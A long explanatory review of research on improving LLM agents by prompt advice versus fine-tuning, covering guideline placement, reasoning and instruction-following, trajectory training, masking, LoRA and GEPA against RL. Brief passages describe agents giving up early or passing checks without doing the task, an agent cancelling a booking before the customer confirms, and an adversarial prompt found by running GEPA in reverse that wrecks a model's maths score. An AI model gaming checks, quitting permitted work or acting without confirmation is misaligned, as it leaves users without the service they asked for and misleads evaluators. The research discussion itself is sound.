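| Lasting guidelines in the system prompt, task-specific ones in the user's message | 35.8% | 1,204 | 141 times | 7,319 |
| Saved guidelines in the system prompt, new ones in the user's message | 43.6% | 1,109 | 139 times | 6,620 |

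Agents made fewer errors but solved fewer tasks when the guidelines were in the user's message instead of the system prompt. Pei and colleagues suggest that the agents treated guidelines in the user's message as direct orders, became too cautious, and gave up early. They call this over-compliance.

The table gives this idea little support. The two versions took almost exactly the same total number of steps, which is hard to explain if agents were giving up early. The gap of about 5 points is eight tasks out of 165 and could easily be chance. Moving the guidelines also changed their content, because SCOPE kept writing new ones in response to what the agents did. A better test would give both versions the same fixed guidelines and measure how often agents quit while they still had promising options.

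All four placements scored higher than using no guidelines, so over-compliance would at most explain why some placements gained less than others. The planning and browsing agents ran on GPT-4.1, which isn't a reasoning model, so this comparison can't show that reasoning made the agents more cautious. With the newer GPT-5.4, SCOPE raised the GAIA score from 49.8% to 67.3%.

Weinberger and Hozez give a clearer example of an instruction that made agents stop too soon. One of their prompts told the agent to inspect more files only when the evidence required it, make the smallest sufficient change, and stop as soon as the acceptance criteria passed. This did no harm on well-specified tasks. But on a task with an ambiguous specification, the agent failed the hidden tests in three of five runs because it hadn't consulted a requirements file in the repository. With the ordinary prompt, it failed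 in none of five. Five runs are very few, but in this case the failure follows directly from the instruction.

### When reasoning makes a model neglect instructions

Reasoning can also make a model worse at following instructions about its answer. In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave models requests with explicit constraints, such as a minimum number of words, with and without a prompt to reason step by step first. When they reasoned, 13 of 14 models met fewer constraints on IFEval, and all 14 did worse on ComplexBench, which combines constraints in more complicated ways.

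The drop varied a lot between models. Llama-3-8B fell from 75.2% to 59.0% on IFEval, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell only from 90.6% to 90.2%. Most of these models had no special training in reasoning, so the result mainly reflects the effect of the step-by-step prompt. Qwen3-235B-A22B, which does have that training, scored almost the same on IFEval with thinking on and off.

Li and colleagues read the outputs to see what had gone wrong. Often the model's reasoning covered the content of its answer but missed a simple rule, such as a word limit or a ban on capital letters. An airline agent could similarly work out that a booking qualifies for a refund but cancel it without waiting for the customer to confirm. In other cases the model added something helpful that broke a rule, such as an extra remark after a required closing phrase. But reasoning helped with some constraints, including producing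 valid JSON and using a rare letter six times.

Li and colleagues also measured attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier word affects the next one. When models reasoned before answering, they put less weight on the words stating the constraints. This fits the idea that reasoning distracts a model from its instructions, but it is a correlation, and Li and colleagues say only that it may explain part of the decline. Llama-3-8B recovered most of the loss, scoring 69.7%, when a trained classifier decided which requests needed reasoning.

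Models are much worse at following instructions about their reasoning than instructions about their answers. *ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested six open reasoning models on 300 questions, each with a rule such as a word limit, a required language or a ban on commas. On average, the models followed the rule 57.3% of the time when it applied to the answer and 15.6% of the time when it applied to the reasoning trace. None of the six ever reasoned in JSON or in capital letters when told to, but DeepSeek-R1 always used the requested language.

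These rules govern the form of a reasoning trace, which developers rarely need to control. A model that ignores them may still follow advice to make a plan or check its work. Weinberger and Hozez's agents did respond when told to think deeply or compare several approaches, though mostly with little benefit.

Training seems able to change a model's tendency to break rules about its reasoning. In *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits*, Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-32B reason under a rule, found the first place where it broke the rule, and replaced just enough text to correct it. The model then continued from there until it broke the rule again. The corrections averaged fewer than two tokens each, and the model was trained to imitate only those tokens. In the offline version, they collected the corrections once; in the online version, they kept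 collecting new ones as the model improved.

| Training for Qwen3-32B | ReasonIF rules followed | New kinds of rule followed | Advanced maths, no rule given |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 2% | 61% |
| SFT on the whole corrected traces | 40% | 5% | 61% |
| RL | 64% | 30% | 60% |
| Corrections only, offline | 87% | 68% | 57% |
| Corrections only, online | 97% | 34% | 59% |

The online version was best at the kinds of rule it had practised, but followed only a third of new ones. The offline version generalised much better, but lost a few more points in mathematics. The accuracy tests didn't include the rules, so they show that the training did little damage to the model's ability, but not whether following advice about its reasoning improves its answers.

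### How ignored advice can still do harm

An instruction can affect a model's reasoning trace whether or not the model follows it, because the model has to read it first. Kwon and colleagues give a small example in which DeepSeek-R1 had to add 10 and 5 while reasoning in fewer than five words. Its trace began, "Hmm, the user wants me to reason with responses under 5 words," which broke the rule by discussing it. The model still answered correctly, but it had used its reasoning on the instruction rather than the sum.

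On a harder task, a model might consider a piece of advice, reject it, and still be influenced by it. A checker that looked only at the agent's actions would record no effect from the advice. In a similar case, Weinberger and Hozez replaced the prompt's line saying which file to change with a false hint that the bug was in the test files. The models then did 4.2 times as much reasoning before their first edit and typically made one more assumption that the code didn't support.

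The false hint didn't clearly lower the success rate. Runs with more unsupported assumptions failed slightly more often, but the correlation was weak (−0.19), and difficult tasks could cause both the assumptions and the failures. Some of the extra deliberation may also have come from removing the line about which file to change. The experiment shows that bad advice can make an agent deliberate more even when the agent eventually gets past it, but it doesn't show that ignored advice causes wrong answers.

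None of these studies tested that directly. Comparing runs that followed the advice with runs that ignored it would be misleading, because a model may ignore advice more often on hard problems. A cleaner test would use Kwon and colleagues' rule about capital letters, which none of the six models ever follows. Researchers could compare accuracy with and without the rule, and any difference would have to come from something other than following it.

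### Adding up the gains and losses

An instruction's overall effect depends on how many tasks need it. Suppose it adds g points to the success rate on the share q of tasks that need it, and costs c points on the rest. Then

net effect = q × g − (1 − q) × c

Suppose an airline adds advice to its agent's prompt about bookings shared by several passengers. In this invented example, the advice raises the success rate by 30 points on those bookings and lowers it by 5 points on all others by distracting the agent. If 20% of requests involve shared bookings, the overall success rate rises by 2 points (0.2 × 30 − 0.8 × 5). If only 5% do, it falls by about 3 points (0.05 × 30 − 0.95 × 5). The gains and losses cancel out when one request in seven involves a shared booking.

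Two teams could therefore test the same paragraph on different sets of requests and correctly reach opposite conclusions. The calculation also suggests why instructions might become less useful as models improve. A stronger model handles more of the shared bookings correctly without help, so q falls. Even if the instructions do no more harm on other requests than before, advice that once raised the average starts to lower it.

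A developer can avoid much of the harm by loading the advice only when a request calls for it, as skills are meant to do. If 20% of requests need the advice, perfect selection would raise the gain from 2 points to 6. Even if the agent loaded the advice for only half of the requests that needed it, and never for the others, the gain would be 3 points, which is still more than the 2 points from always loading it.

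## How does fine-tuning on agent trajectories work, and when does it fail?

Advice in a prompt takes up space in every request, including those that don't need it. Fine-tuning instead changes the model's default behavior, usually by training it to imitate successful agent runs. This has doubled or tripled some agents' scores, but a model can also pick up bad habits from those runs, or learn what to do only in the situations they cover.

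### From tasks to training examples

Few developers have enough records of real agent runs to train on, and privacy rules may stop them from using the ones they have. Most training trajectories are therefore synthetic, according to a survey by Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents*. A capable "teacher" model carries out a set of tasks, and a smaller or cheaper "student" model learns from the records.

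To train a support agent, an airline would first write several thousand customer requests, each with a matching booking database. It would run the teacher model on all of them, check each final database with a program, and throw away the failed runs. It would then put the remaining runs in the exact format the student model will see in use, train the student on them, and test it on requests not in the training data.

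The hard part is producing tasks that are possible, varied and easy to check. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Davinci-Tool*, used two methods, one of which relies on existing software, such as simulated calendars and shops. They had a model explore the software and recorded what it achieved. They then generated a request for that result, reset the software, and had a model carry out the request. The run counted only if it reached the recorded result, apart from details such as timestamps. The model had hints from the exploration, but they left these out of the training examples.

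They also built 191 artificial services, from clinics to insurance offices, and linked up to four at a time for tasks that span several services. Each task came with small programs that checked every requirement. If a target was already met before the agent did anything, they rewrote the task. An airline would need to take similar care. Otherwise, a teacher that gave up immediately on the uninsured economy booking would pass the check, as on τ-bench, and its run would become an example for the student to copy.

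Checking the final state also misses bad steps along the way, such as cancelling a booking before the customer confirms. For the runs on existing software, Yuan and colleagues also checked whether the tool calls agreed with earlier results and came in a sensible order. The final dataset has 30,395 trajectories, averaging about six tool calls each. About 3% were longer than the training limit of 32,768 tokens, so the training software cut them off and the student did not train on their endings.

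### Which tokens the model learns from

Training presents the model with a trajectory and adjusts its weights to make the agent's part of the text more probable. The quantity to reduce, called the loss, is

L(θ) = −Σ log π_θ(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where the sum runs only over the tokens the agent wrote. If the student gives the teacher's next token a probability of 90%, that token adds about 0.1 to the loss. If it gives the token a probability of 1%, it adds 4.6, so the largest corrections come where the student would have done something else.

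For the refund request, the training software would divide the trajectory like this:

| Part of the trajectory | Content | Counts in the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Fare rules and tool definitions | No |
| Customer's request | Cancel an economy booking | No |
| Agent's question | Asks for the reservation number and reason | Yes |
| Customer's answer | Gives both | No |
| Agent's reasoning and tool call | Decides to look up the booking and calls `get_reservation_details` | Yes |
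| Tool result | Economy fare, booked three days ago, no insurance | No |
| Agent's reasoning and reply | Compares the record with the rules and declines | Yes |

Leaving text out of the loss is called masking. The student still uses the masked text to make its predictions, but it isn't trained to write it. *What Broke & Why* (2026) warns that a model trained to write tool results will learn to invent them. The airline's agent might make up a plausible booking record instead of looking up the real one. *AgentMath* (2025) masks code interpreter output so that the model doesn't memorise it.

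Masking is standard practice, but the evidence that it is necessary is weak. In *Don't Mask the Environment*, Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen3 models on 50,000 command-line trajectories, both with the terminal's output masked from the loss and with it included. After SFT, Qwen3-4B solved 4.5% of Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks with masking and 4.4% without. After the same RL training, the masked version solved 5.6% and the unmasked version 7.2%.

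After RL, the unmasked version of Qwen3-8B succeeded less often than the masked version on a single attempt (11.0% against 12.3%), but it solved more of the tasks at least once when given 16 attempts (27.0% against 23.6%). Zhang and colleagues think predicting the terminal's output helps a model remember what commands do. Ordinary masked training had made their models worse at this prediction than before training.

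*Impact of prompt masking on LLM agent planning performance*, an earlier and much smaller experiment, also found no significant difference, with an agent's planner passing 85% of its tests with masking and 88% without. Neither experiment measured how often agents invented results. That danger may be limited in practice, because the agent's software normally stops the model after a tool call and inserts the real result.

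### Training a small part of the weights

Updating every weight in a large model takes a lot of memory, because the training software has to store several extra numbers for each one. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of this by freezing the original weights and learning a small correction. If W is one of the model's weight matrices, with d rows and k columns, the adapted matrix is

W′ = W + BA

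where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and r is small. If d and k are both 4,096 and r is 16, W contains almost 17 million numbers, while B and A together contain about 131,000, less than 1% as many.

The loss and the masking stay the same. The developer can store the correction, called an adapter, as a separate file and remove it to get the original model back. An airline could keep one adapter for refunds and another for lost baggage. But a small adapter can represent only a limited range of changes, which may not be enough for a large and varied dataset.

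### How much agents have gained

Early work on tool use mostly taught models to turn a single instruction into a correctly written call. In 2023, FireAct instead fine-tuned models on whole ReAct-style trajectories from GPT-4. AgentTuning, from the same year, mixed trajectories with ordinary questions and answers to help the model keep its general abilities. In 2024, Agent-FLAN separated learning the output format from learning to reason, and added examples in which the agent should not call a tool.

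Davinci-Tool shows how far the method has come. Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen3-Coder-30B, an open coding model, on their 30,395 trajectories. They also trained the same model on Toucan-1.5M, a far larger public dataset, with the same settings:

| Test | Before training | Toucan data | Davinci data |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, retail | 68.7% | 65.8% | 73.7% |
| τ²-bench, telecom | 36.0% | 89.5% | 96.5% |
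| BFCL v4, multi-turn | 30.4% | 41.9% | 60.6% |
| MCP-Atlas (tasks across many tool servers) | 16.9% | 22.5% | 52.8% |

These figures are for SFT alone. The higher scores in the paper's abstract include a second stage of training.

The smaller dataset did better on every test, so the quality and variety of the trajectories mattered more than their number. On MCP-Atlas, most of the benefit seems to have come from tasks that cross between services. Training on only the 8,545 trajectories from those tasks gave a score of 47.2%, while training on either of the other two parts of the dataset gave less than 30%.

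The gain on τ²-bench came almost entirely from telecom, where the customer also has tools. The five-point rise in retail amounts to only about six tasks. Many of the original model's telecom failures were basic. In the tasks that training fixed, 12.7% of the original model's tool calls had returned errors, and 18 calls had used a placeholder for the customer's identity. Both problems disappeared after training, as did the broken fragments of output that had ended some runs on MCP-Atlas.

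A good prompt might have prevented some of these mistakes, since a few lines of working advice greatly improved Qwen3-4B. But smaller models also improved a lot after training on thousands of complete runs. Training on the same data raised Qwen3-8B's score on τ²-bench from 32.5% to 74.6%, and Qwen3-14B's from 33.4% to 76.8%.

Yuan and colleagues ran 1,116 tasks once before training and once after, and found that 441 went from failure to success and 78 from success to failure. Some of these changes are presumably due to chance. The counts also don't quite fit the SFT model, because for retail they imply a score of 79.8% after training, which is the final model's score, while the SFT model scored 73.7%.

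### Why the best agent was the worst teacher

It seems natural to choose the strongest available agent as the teacher. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, found that this can be a mistake. They turned questions from Stack Overflow, a programming help site, into command-line tasks that a program could check. They then selected 8,100 tasks that four teachers had all solved, and trained two Qwen3 students on each teacher's runs. All the scores below are from Terminal-Bench 2.0:

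| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Average turns per run | Qwen3-8B student | Qwen3-32B student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4% | 3.8 | 5.6% | 15.4% |
| GLM-5 | 56.2% | 5.4 | 8.6% | 19.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 52.5% | 6.7 | 8.6% | 17.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.3% | 7.3 | 10.5% | 20.6% |

Training on the strongest agent's trajectories produced the weakest students, while the weakest agent's trajectories produced the strongest. Yang and colleagues attribute this to how often the teachers inspected files and folders before acting. Of the commands that changed something, 13.4% of DeepSeek's came after a command that inspected the same file or folder, compared with only 2.5% of Opus's. Opus could often guess correctly what a folder contained, but a weaker student that copies this approach will guess wrong more often. Opus had also generated the tasks, which may have made them easier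 for it to solve without looking.

Longer runs don't necessarily make better training data. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a 32B student on either the shortest or the longest of DeepSeek's successful runs on the same hard tasks, and the student did slightly better with the shortest (13.9% against 12.7%).

They also masked the turns in which DeepSeek only inspected things, so that the students saw those turns but weren't trained to produce them. The 32B student's score fell from 20.6% to 13.8%. This removed about 40% of the turns from the loss, so some of the fall may be due to less training. In a fairer comparison, which masked the same number of turns each time, the student scored 17.2% when they masked inspections relevant to a later action and 19.7% when they masked other inspections. That fits their explanation, but Terminal-Bench 2.0 has only 89 tasks, so the gap is about two tasks per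 run.

In the most direct test, Yang and colleagues changed the teacher's behaviour by adding two lines to Opus's system prompt. They instructed it to inspect the environment and relevant files as thoroughly as possible, and to make changes only after verifying what was there. They then collected new runs on the same 8,100 tasks and trained the 32B student again. Its score rose from 15.4% to 19.5%, a gain of between three and four tasks per run.

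The new prompt also raised Opus's pass rate, from 88.7% to 95.4% on about 15,000 of the tasks that Yang and colleagues had built for training, which is far too many for the rise to be chance. They did not report its Terminal-Bench score with the new prompt. So a strong agent gained from advice about how to work, even though it could presumably have inspected the files without being told. The same two lines also improved the student through its training data, though that gain is less certain because the student's test was much smaller.

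Filtering out the teacher's failed runs may also matter less than it seems. Yang and colleagues trained students on 2,500 runs in which DeepSeek had failed. The 32B student scored 16.1%, slightly higher than when it was trained on 8,100 successful runs from Opus. The 8B student rose only from 2.5% to 3.5%, so a small student may be unable to separate good working habits from a wrong solution.

Yang and colleagues trained their final 32B model on about 12,800 successful and 2,500 failed DeepSeek runs, which raised its score from 3.4% to 24.3%. Training on Nemotron-Terminal, a dataset of 490,500 trajectories, had raised the same model's score to 27.4%. When they trained on three random samples of 15,000 trajectories from that dataset, the scores were between 17.2% and 19.9%.

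### Does the agent learn to reason, or to act without reasoning?

Trajectories often include the teacher's written reasoning. If the student scores better after training on them, it could have learned to reason its way to better actions, or it could now be picking the right action directly from the prompt, with its reasoning adding no more than before. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these two explanations in *Where Do CoT Training Gains Land in LLM based Agents?*

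Researchers trained Qwen3 models of several sizes on successful GPT-5.4 trajectories from the function-calling benchmark BFCL and two text-based simulations, ALFWorld (household chores) and ScienceWorld (school science experiments). At several points in training, they had each model choose its next action both with and without reasoning first. To make a model act immediately, the software started its reply with the marker that opens an action.

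Actions chosen with and without reasoning first improved at about the same rate, so reasoning kept roughly the same advantage throughout training. The two kinds of action also matched increasingly often. Much of what the models learned was therefore available before they had written any reasoning. An airline agent, for example, would see an uninsured economy booking and refuse the request without reasoning about it, which is fine for familiar cases but risky for a new fare type.

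Liu, Wang and colleagues also replaced the model's reasoning with part of a trace from another situation that led to a different action. The longer a model had trained, the more often it kept the action it would have chosen without reasoning. They take this as a sign that the prompt had gained more control over the action. But they chose the trace at random, and a good agent should ignore reasoning about a different problem. When Li and Goyal inserted digressions into reasoning traces, they counted returning to the original problem as a success. The result would be more worrying if the model had also ignored sound reasoning about its own task.

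Part of the explanation may be that agents have long prompts, full of instructions and past steps. When the models chose an action, nearly 80% of their attention fell on the prompt and the rest on the reasoning. Attention also affects training. Along one of the paths through the network, the correction that an action sends back to an earlier token i is

αᵢ × δ

where αᵢ is the attention paid to that token and δ is the same for every token. A long prompt therefore receives most of the correction. In direct measurements, its share was between 73% and 85%. This makes it plausible that training strengthens the route from prompt to action, though a large share doesn't prove that the reasoning was unimportant. The fare rules and the booking record are in the prompt, and the agent ought to use them.

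The proposed remedy is simple. For a random 30% of the training examples, Liu, Wang and colleagues left the action out of the loss and trained the model only on the reasoning. They tried this with SFT and with RL, and tested the models on kinds of task they had held back from training. These are the success rates after RL:

| Held-back tasks | Qwen3-4B, usual loss | Qwen3-4B, reduced | Qwen3-8B, usual loss | Qwen3-8B, reduced |
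|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 44% | 52% | 86% | 89% |
| ScienceWorld | 22% | 24% | 40% | 44% |
| BFCL | 61% | 64% | 63% | 69% |

All six scores improved, and each is an average over three runs. With SFT, most combinations of model and task improved too. The remedy seems worth trying, but why it works is less clear. In SFT with Qwen3-8B, removing the action from 10% of the examples helped almost as much as removing it from 70%. If the gain came from weakening the route from prompt to action, the amount removed should probably have mattered more. Leaving out some of the loss may instead have kept the model from fitting its training examples too closely.

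### Dead ends and missing steps

Even a successful trajectory can contain failed searches and repeated checks, and SFT trains the student to reproduce those as well. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning*, found that it matters how these steps are deleted. They trained Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B-Thinking, a reasoning model, using 6,196 trajectories of agents using search tools to answer questions about images.

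In their method, GPT-5.4 marked which steps used information from which earlier ones. A program then repeatedly removed any step whose result no later step needed. For comparison, they also had a language model go through the middle steps and decide directly which were redundant. The table shows average accuracy on four sets of questions:

| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 44.7% |
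| Original trajectories | 48.4% |
| Dead ends removed by following dependencies | 50.0% |
| Steps removed on a model's judgement | 44.3% |

The cruder method eliminated the entire benefit of training. Chen and colleagues explain that it sometimes removed a step but kept later steps that relied on what the agent had found there. In the edited trajectories, the agent stated facts without looking them up, and the student learned to do the same. An airline could cause this by deleting the booking lookup from a trajectory but keeping the refusal that depended on it.

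The gain over training on the original trajectories, 1.7 points on about 1,100 questions, is small enough that it could be chance. More convincingly, the student trained on the pruned data used about 30% fewer tokens per question, because it copied fewer dead ends.

Changing the format of trajectories can also make the trained agent worse. In another version of the training data, Chen and colleagues merged steps that started from the same information, so one turn could contain several tool results, although the agent made one call per turn in use. Student models trained on the most heavily merged data were two to three times as likely to hit the 128-round limit as those trained with a stricter merging rule. Rewriting the reasoning from the merged steps into one coherent passage removed most of the difference.

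### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

During SFT, the student always predicts the next token of a run that the teacher has carried out correctly so far. After training, it has to continue from its own actions, which may include mistakes. Suppose the airline's agent mistypes a reservation number and gets another customer's booking. If the teacher never made this mistake, no training example shows how to notice it and start again, so the student may treat the wrong record as the right one.

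This matters more for long tasks. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of going wrong at each step. If it always recovers immediately, it averages 0.2 wrong steps in a 10-step run and 0.8 in a 40-step run. If every step after the first mistake is also wrong, the averages rise to about 1 and 13, so a run four times as long has more than 12 times as many wrong steps. Real agents recover some of the time, so they fall between these extremes.

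Xu and colleagues' survey likewise describes models trained by SFT as short-sighted imitators that struggle to correct themselves on long tasks, but it presents this as a general limitation and gives no measurements.

One possible solution is to train on trajectories in which the teacher makes mistakes and recovers, but Yang and colleagues' results aren't encouraging. DeepSeek's longest successful runs contained more turns with errors than its shortest ones, but students trained on them did no better. Yang and colleagues also tried keeping only the 1,700 tasks on which no teacher's run contained an error message. The 32B student trained on DeepSeek's runs of those tasks still scored 19.1%, compared with 20.6% for the full 8,100. The teacher may make different mistakes from the student, in which case training on its recoveries would be of limited use.

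A more direct solution is to train the student on situations it gets into by itself, as Yuan and colleagues did in their second stage. They let the SFT model attempt a task and chose up to ten points in its run. At each point, they reset the software, sampled two alternative decisions, and let the model continue from each to the end. When one decision led to success and the other to failure, they trained the model to prefer the first, using direct preference optimisation (DPO).

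With 1,150 of these pairs, the model's average rose from 85.1% to 88.2% on τ²-bench, from 60.6% to 62.8% on BFCL, and from 52.8% to 56.2% on MCP-Atlas. The gains are small, and the MCP-Atlas gain is only three tasks out of 89, but they came from very little data and after SFT had already fixed many of the easier problems.

### When multi-turn training lowered multi-turn scores

Liu and colleagues found that a few added instructions greatly improved Qwen3-4B's tool calling. They also tried training the same model on two sets of about 700 examples, one of single requests and one of multi-turn conversations. The model's multi-turn BFCL score fell from 22.7% to 20.2% after training on single requests, and to 15.9% after training on conversations, which should have been better practice for the test.

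This looks like a failure of imitation, even though the model was trained with RL rather than SFT. Unusually for RL, the model wrote only the next step of a conversation taken from the dataset, instead of working through the whole conversation by itself. As in SFT, it never had to continue from its own mistakes. It got a reward of 1 if its tool calls exactly matched the ones in the dataset and 0 otherwise, so a reasonable alternative, such as looking up the customer before the booking, would have earned 0.

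Liu and colleagues suggest that the multi-turn data was noisy, because an early step marked as correct can be a poor choice that causes trouble later. That may be right, but they didn't test it by cleaning the data and training again. They also treated the two sets differently. They removed the easiest examples from the single-request set but not the multi-turn set, and the reward required the model to write out its reasoning in the right format only on the single-request set. Each result comes from one training run, so another run might have given a smaller drop.

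They then trained Qwen3-4B on 2,600 multi-turn examples selected more carefully from a different dataset. This time the model improved, from 37.2% with the stronger prompt to 39.4%.

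## Which works better on the same model and task?

Liu and colleagues improved Qwen3-4B's tool calling far more by adding instructions than by training it with RL. Yuan and colleagues used SFT to greatly improve models that had only their ordinary prompts. Neither result shows which method is better, because each team gave one method more attention than the other.

### What a fair comparison needs

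Suppose the airline has records of 1,000 customer requests with known correct outcomes, and wants to know whether to rewrite its agent's prompt or train the model. Both attempts should start from the same model, with the same tools and scaffold. Both also need serious effort, since a model trained on carefully prepared data will usually beat one with an unedited prompt. The airline should use the same requests, perhaps 600, to improve the prompt and to train the model, and another 200 to choose the best prompt or version of the weights. It should save the last 200 for a single final test.

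Even then, a small gap means little. If the tuned prompt gets 60% of the 200 test requests right and the trained model gets 65%, the standard error of the difference is roughly

√(0.60 × 0.40 / 200 + 0.65 × 0.35 / 200) ≈ 4.8 points

so the 5-point lead could easily be chance. The airline should also repeat both the training and the prompt search with several random seeds, because a single run of either can be lucky.

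Testing all four combinations of old and new prompts and weights is also worthwhile, because a trained model may no longer need a long prompt, or may have come to depend on one.

### How GEPA tunes a prompt

A comparison like this needs a systematic way to tune the prompt. One widely used method is GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, which Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) introduced in *GEPA*. It starts with a simple prompt and a set of training tasks, and repeats these steps:

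1. GEPA picks a prompt from its pool and runs the system on a few training tasks, recording the trajectories and scores.
2. A language model reads the prompt, the trajectories, the scores and any written feedback, such as a compiler's error message. It works out which parts of the prompt led to the failures.
3. The same model writes a revised prompt.
4. GEPA runs the revised prompt on the same few tasks. If the score improves, the prompt joins the pool, and GEPA scores it on a larger validation set.

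When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average validation score.

If the airline's agent refunded an uninsured economy booking, for example, the feedback might be that the database should not have changed. The model could then add an instruction for the agent to check for insurance before cancelling a booking.

Always revising the best prompt so far tends to get the search stuck. GEPA instead keeps any prompt that does best on at least one validation task, unless another prompt does at least as well on every task and better on some. For example, one prompt might handle refunds best and another lost baggage, and GEPA would keep both. The more tasks a prompt leads on, the more likely GEPA is to revise it next. On four tasks with Qwen3-8B, this method raised the average score from 48.8% to 61.3%, compared with 54.9% for always revising the top prompt.

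GEPA's finished prompts are detailed. In one system that answers questions needing facts from several documents, the original instruction for writing a second search query was a single line. GEPA expanded it to about a page for GPT-4.1 Mini. The new instruction included advice to look for what the first search had missed. For example, if the first document gave the population of a small parish but the question was about the wider region, the model should search for the region.

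### GEPA against reinforcement learning

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common RL method. In GRPO, the model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt gets an "advantage":

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ

where rᵢ is the attempt's score, r̄ is the group's average and σ is its standard deviation. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If two attempts out of eight succeed, each success gets about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. GEPA can still learn from it, because it can read what went wrong.

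These are the results for Qwen3-8B:

| Test | No tuning | GRPO | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3% | 43.3% | 62.3% |
| HoVer (checking claims against several documents) | 35.3% | 38.7% | 52.3% |
| PUPA (using an outside model without revealing private details) | 80.8% | 86.7% | 91.9% |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 36.9% | 35.9% | 38.6% |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7% | 51.3% | 52.0% |
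| AIME 2025 | 27.3% | 38.0% | 32.0% |

GEPA scored about 6 points higher than GRPO on average. It also needed far fewer attempts at the tasks, about 1,800 to 7,100 per test compared with 24,000 for GRPO. GRPO scored higher only on AIME, where its 6-point lead equals about two of the 30 problems.

The comparison is fairly good because both methods used the same model and training tasks and were tested on separate questions. But the table has only one score for each method on each test, with no range from repeated runs, so the small gaps on IFBench and LiveBench-Math may be due to chance. GEPA also had more information, because it used written feedback while GRPO used only a score.

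GRPO's results are suspiciously weak, too. After 24,000 attempts, it had raised the HotpotQA score by one point and slightly lowered the IFBench score. Agrawal and colleagues trained with LoRA, but report a similar result from updating all the weights. The training may have been too short.

The comparison is also with RL, not SFT, so it doesn't show that a tuned prompt would beat training on good trajectories. The tests are quite different from a τ-bench conversation, too. The HotpotQA system searches, summarises and searches again in a fixed order, while the airline agent has to decide what to do next.

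Automatically tuning a prompt doesn't always help. A variant of GEPA that merges parts of different candidate prompts scored 28.2% on IFBench, almost 9 points below the untuned prompt. MIPROv2, another optimiser, lowered the AIME score from 27.3% to 20.0%.

Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse, searching for a prompt that would make GPT-5 Mini fail without contradicting the task. The resulting prompt surrounded the instruction about answer format with facts about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins. GPT-5 Mini's score on AIME 2025 fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because it copied the placeholder from the format instruction instead of filling in its answer. Extra text can therefore badly hurt a reasoning model's score, although this drop is weak evidence that the text made the model worse at mathematics.

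### A longer training run reversed the result

Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026) also compared GEPA with RL on Qwen3-8B in *Learning, Fast and Slow*, but they trained for much longer. They tested on CodeIO, in which the model predicts a program's output, and HoVer-hard, which uses difficult claims from HoVer.

| Method | CodeIO | HoVer-hard |
|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 22.8% | 2.6% |
| GEPA only | 30.2% | 10.1% |
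| RL only | 41.4% | 19.7% |
| GEPA once, then RL | 41.5% | 19.3% |
| GEPA and RL in alternation | 43.7% | 22.9% |

This time RL beat the tuned prompt by about 10 points on both tests. On CodeIO, the model had made about 280,000 attempts by the time of the comparison, more than 11 times as many as in Agrawal and colleagues' tests. The two studies also used different tasks and RL methods, so training length may not be the only reason for the reversal. But a tuned prompt seems to give quick gains that RL can overtake with enough training.

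The balance also depends on the task. When Tiwari and colleagues trained a model on mathematics with both methods, nearly all of its gain came from updating the weights, which raised its score from 20.0% to 47.2%. They had built that model by SFT, and it was worse at following instructions than the standard Qwen3-8B, so it may have made poor use of the prompts.

GEPA may not find the best available prompt, either. In *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs*, Sayana, Todi and Jash (2026) used RL to train a small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, to write prompts for the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose weights stayed fixed. On Web of Lies, a set of logic puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 52.5% with the starting prompt, 67.5% with GEPA's and 90.1% with the trained model's. On a bracket-matching task, the scores were 63.3%, 79.2% and 91.3%.

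Those two tests each had fewer than 50 questions, but the gap on the logic puzzles is too large to be chance. Sayana and colleagues also report a rise from 74% to 91% on tool-use tasks from τ-bench. They didn't train the larger model for comparison, so this doesn't show how prompting compares with training, but a model that does worse with a GEPA prompt than with RL can still improve a lot with a better prompt.

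### Tuning the prompt and the weights together

A developer with access to the weights can also combine prompt search with fine-tuning. Tiwari and colleagues alternate between the two. GEPA first searches for prompts that suit the current weights and keeps up to eight. RL then updates the weights for six steps, dividing its attempts among those prompts, and the cycle repeats.

The prompts can help RL get started. On an artificial task of finding a path through a network, the untrained model almost never succeeded, so RL had nearly nothing to reinforce and made no visible progress for about 250 steps. With GEPA, the model began to improve at around step 50, because written feedback on failed paths led to prompts that let the model solve a few problems.

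In the main tests, alternating scored 2 to 3 points higher than RL alone. Tuning the prompt once before RL gave no lasting benefit, even when Tiwari and colleagues gave that search as large a budget as all the searches in the alternating method combined. RL apparently learned the same things without the tuned prompt.

Tuning the prompt after RL worked better than RL alone. On 221 HoVer-hard problems, with a slightly different scoring method, RL alone scored 16.4%, RL followed by prompt tuning with GEPA scored 19.3%, and alternating between the two scored 21.2%. Alternating gained only about four problems over tuning the prompt after RL, so a developer who has already trained a model can probably get much of the benefit by tuning its prompt.

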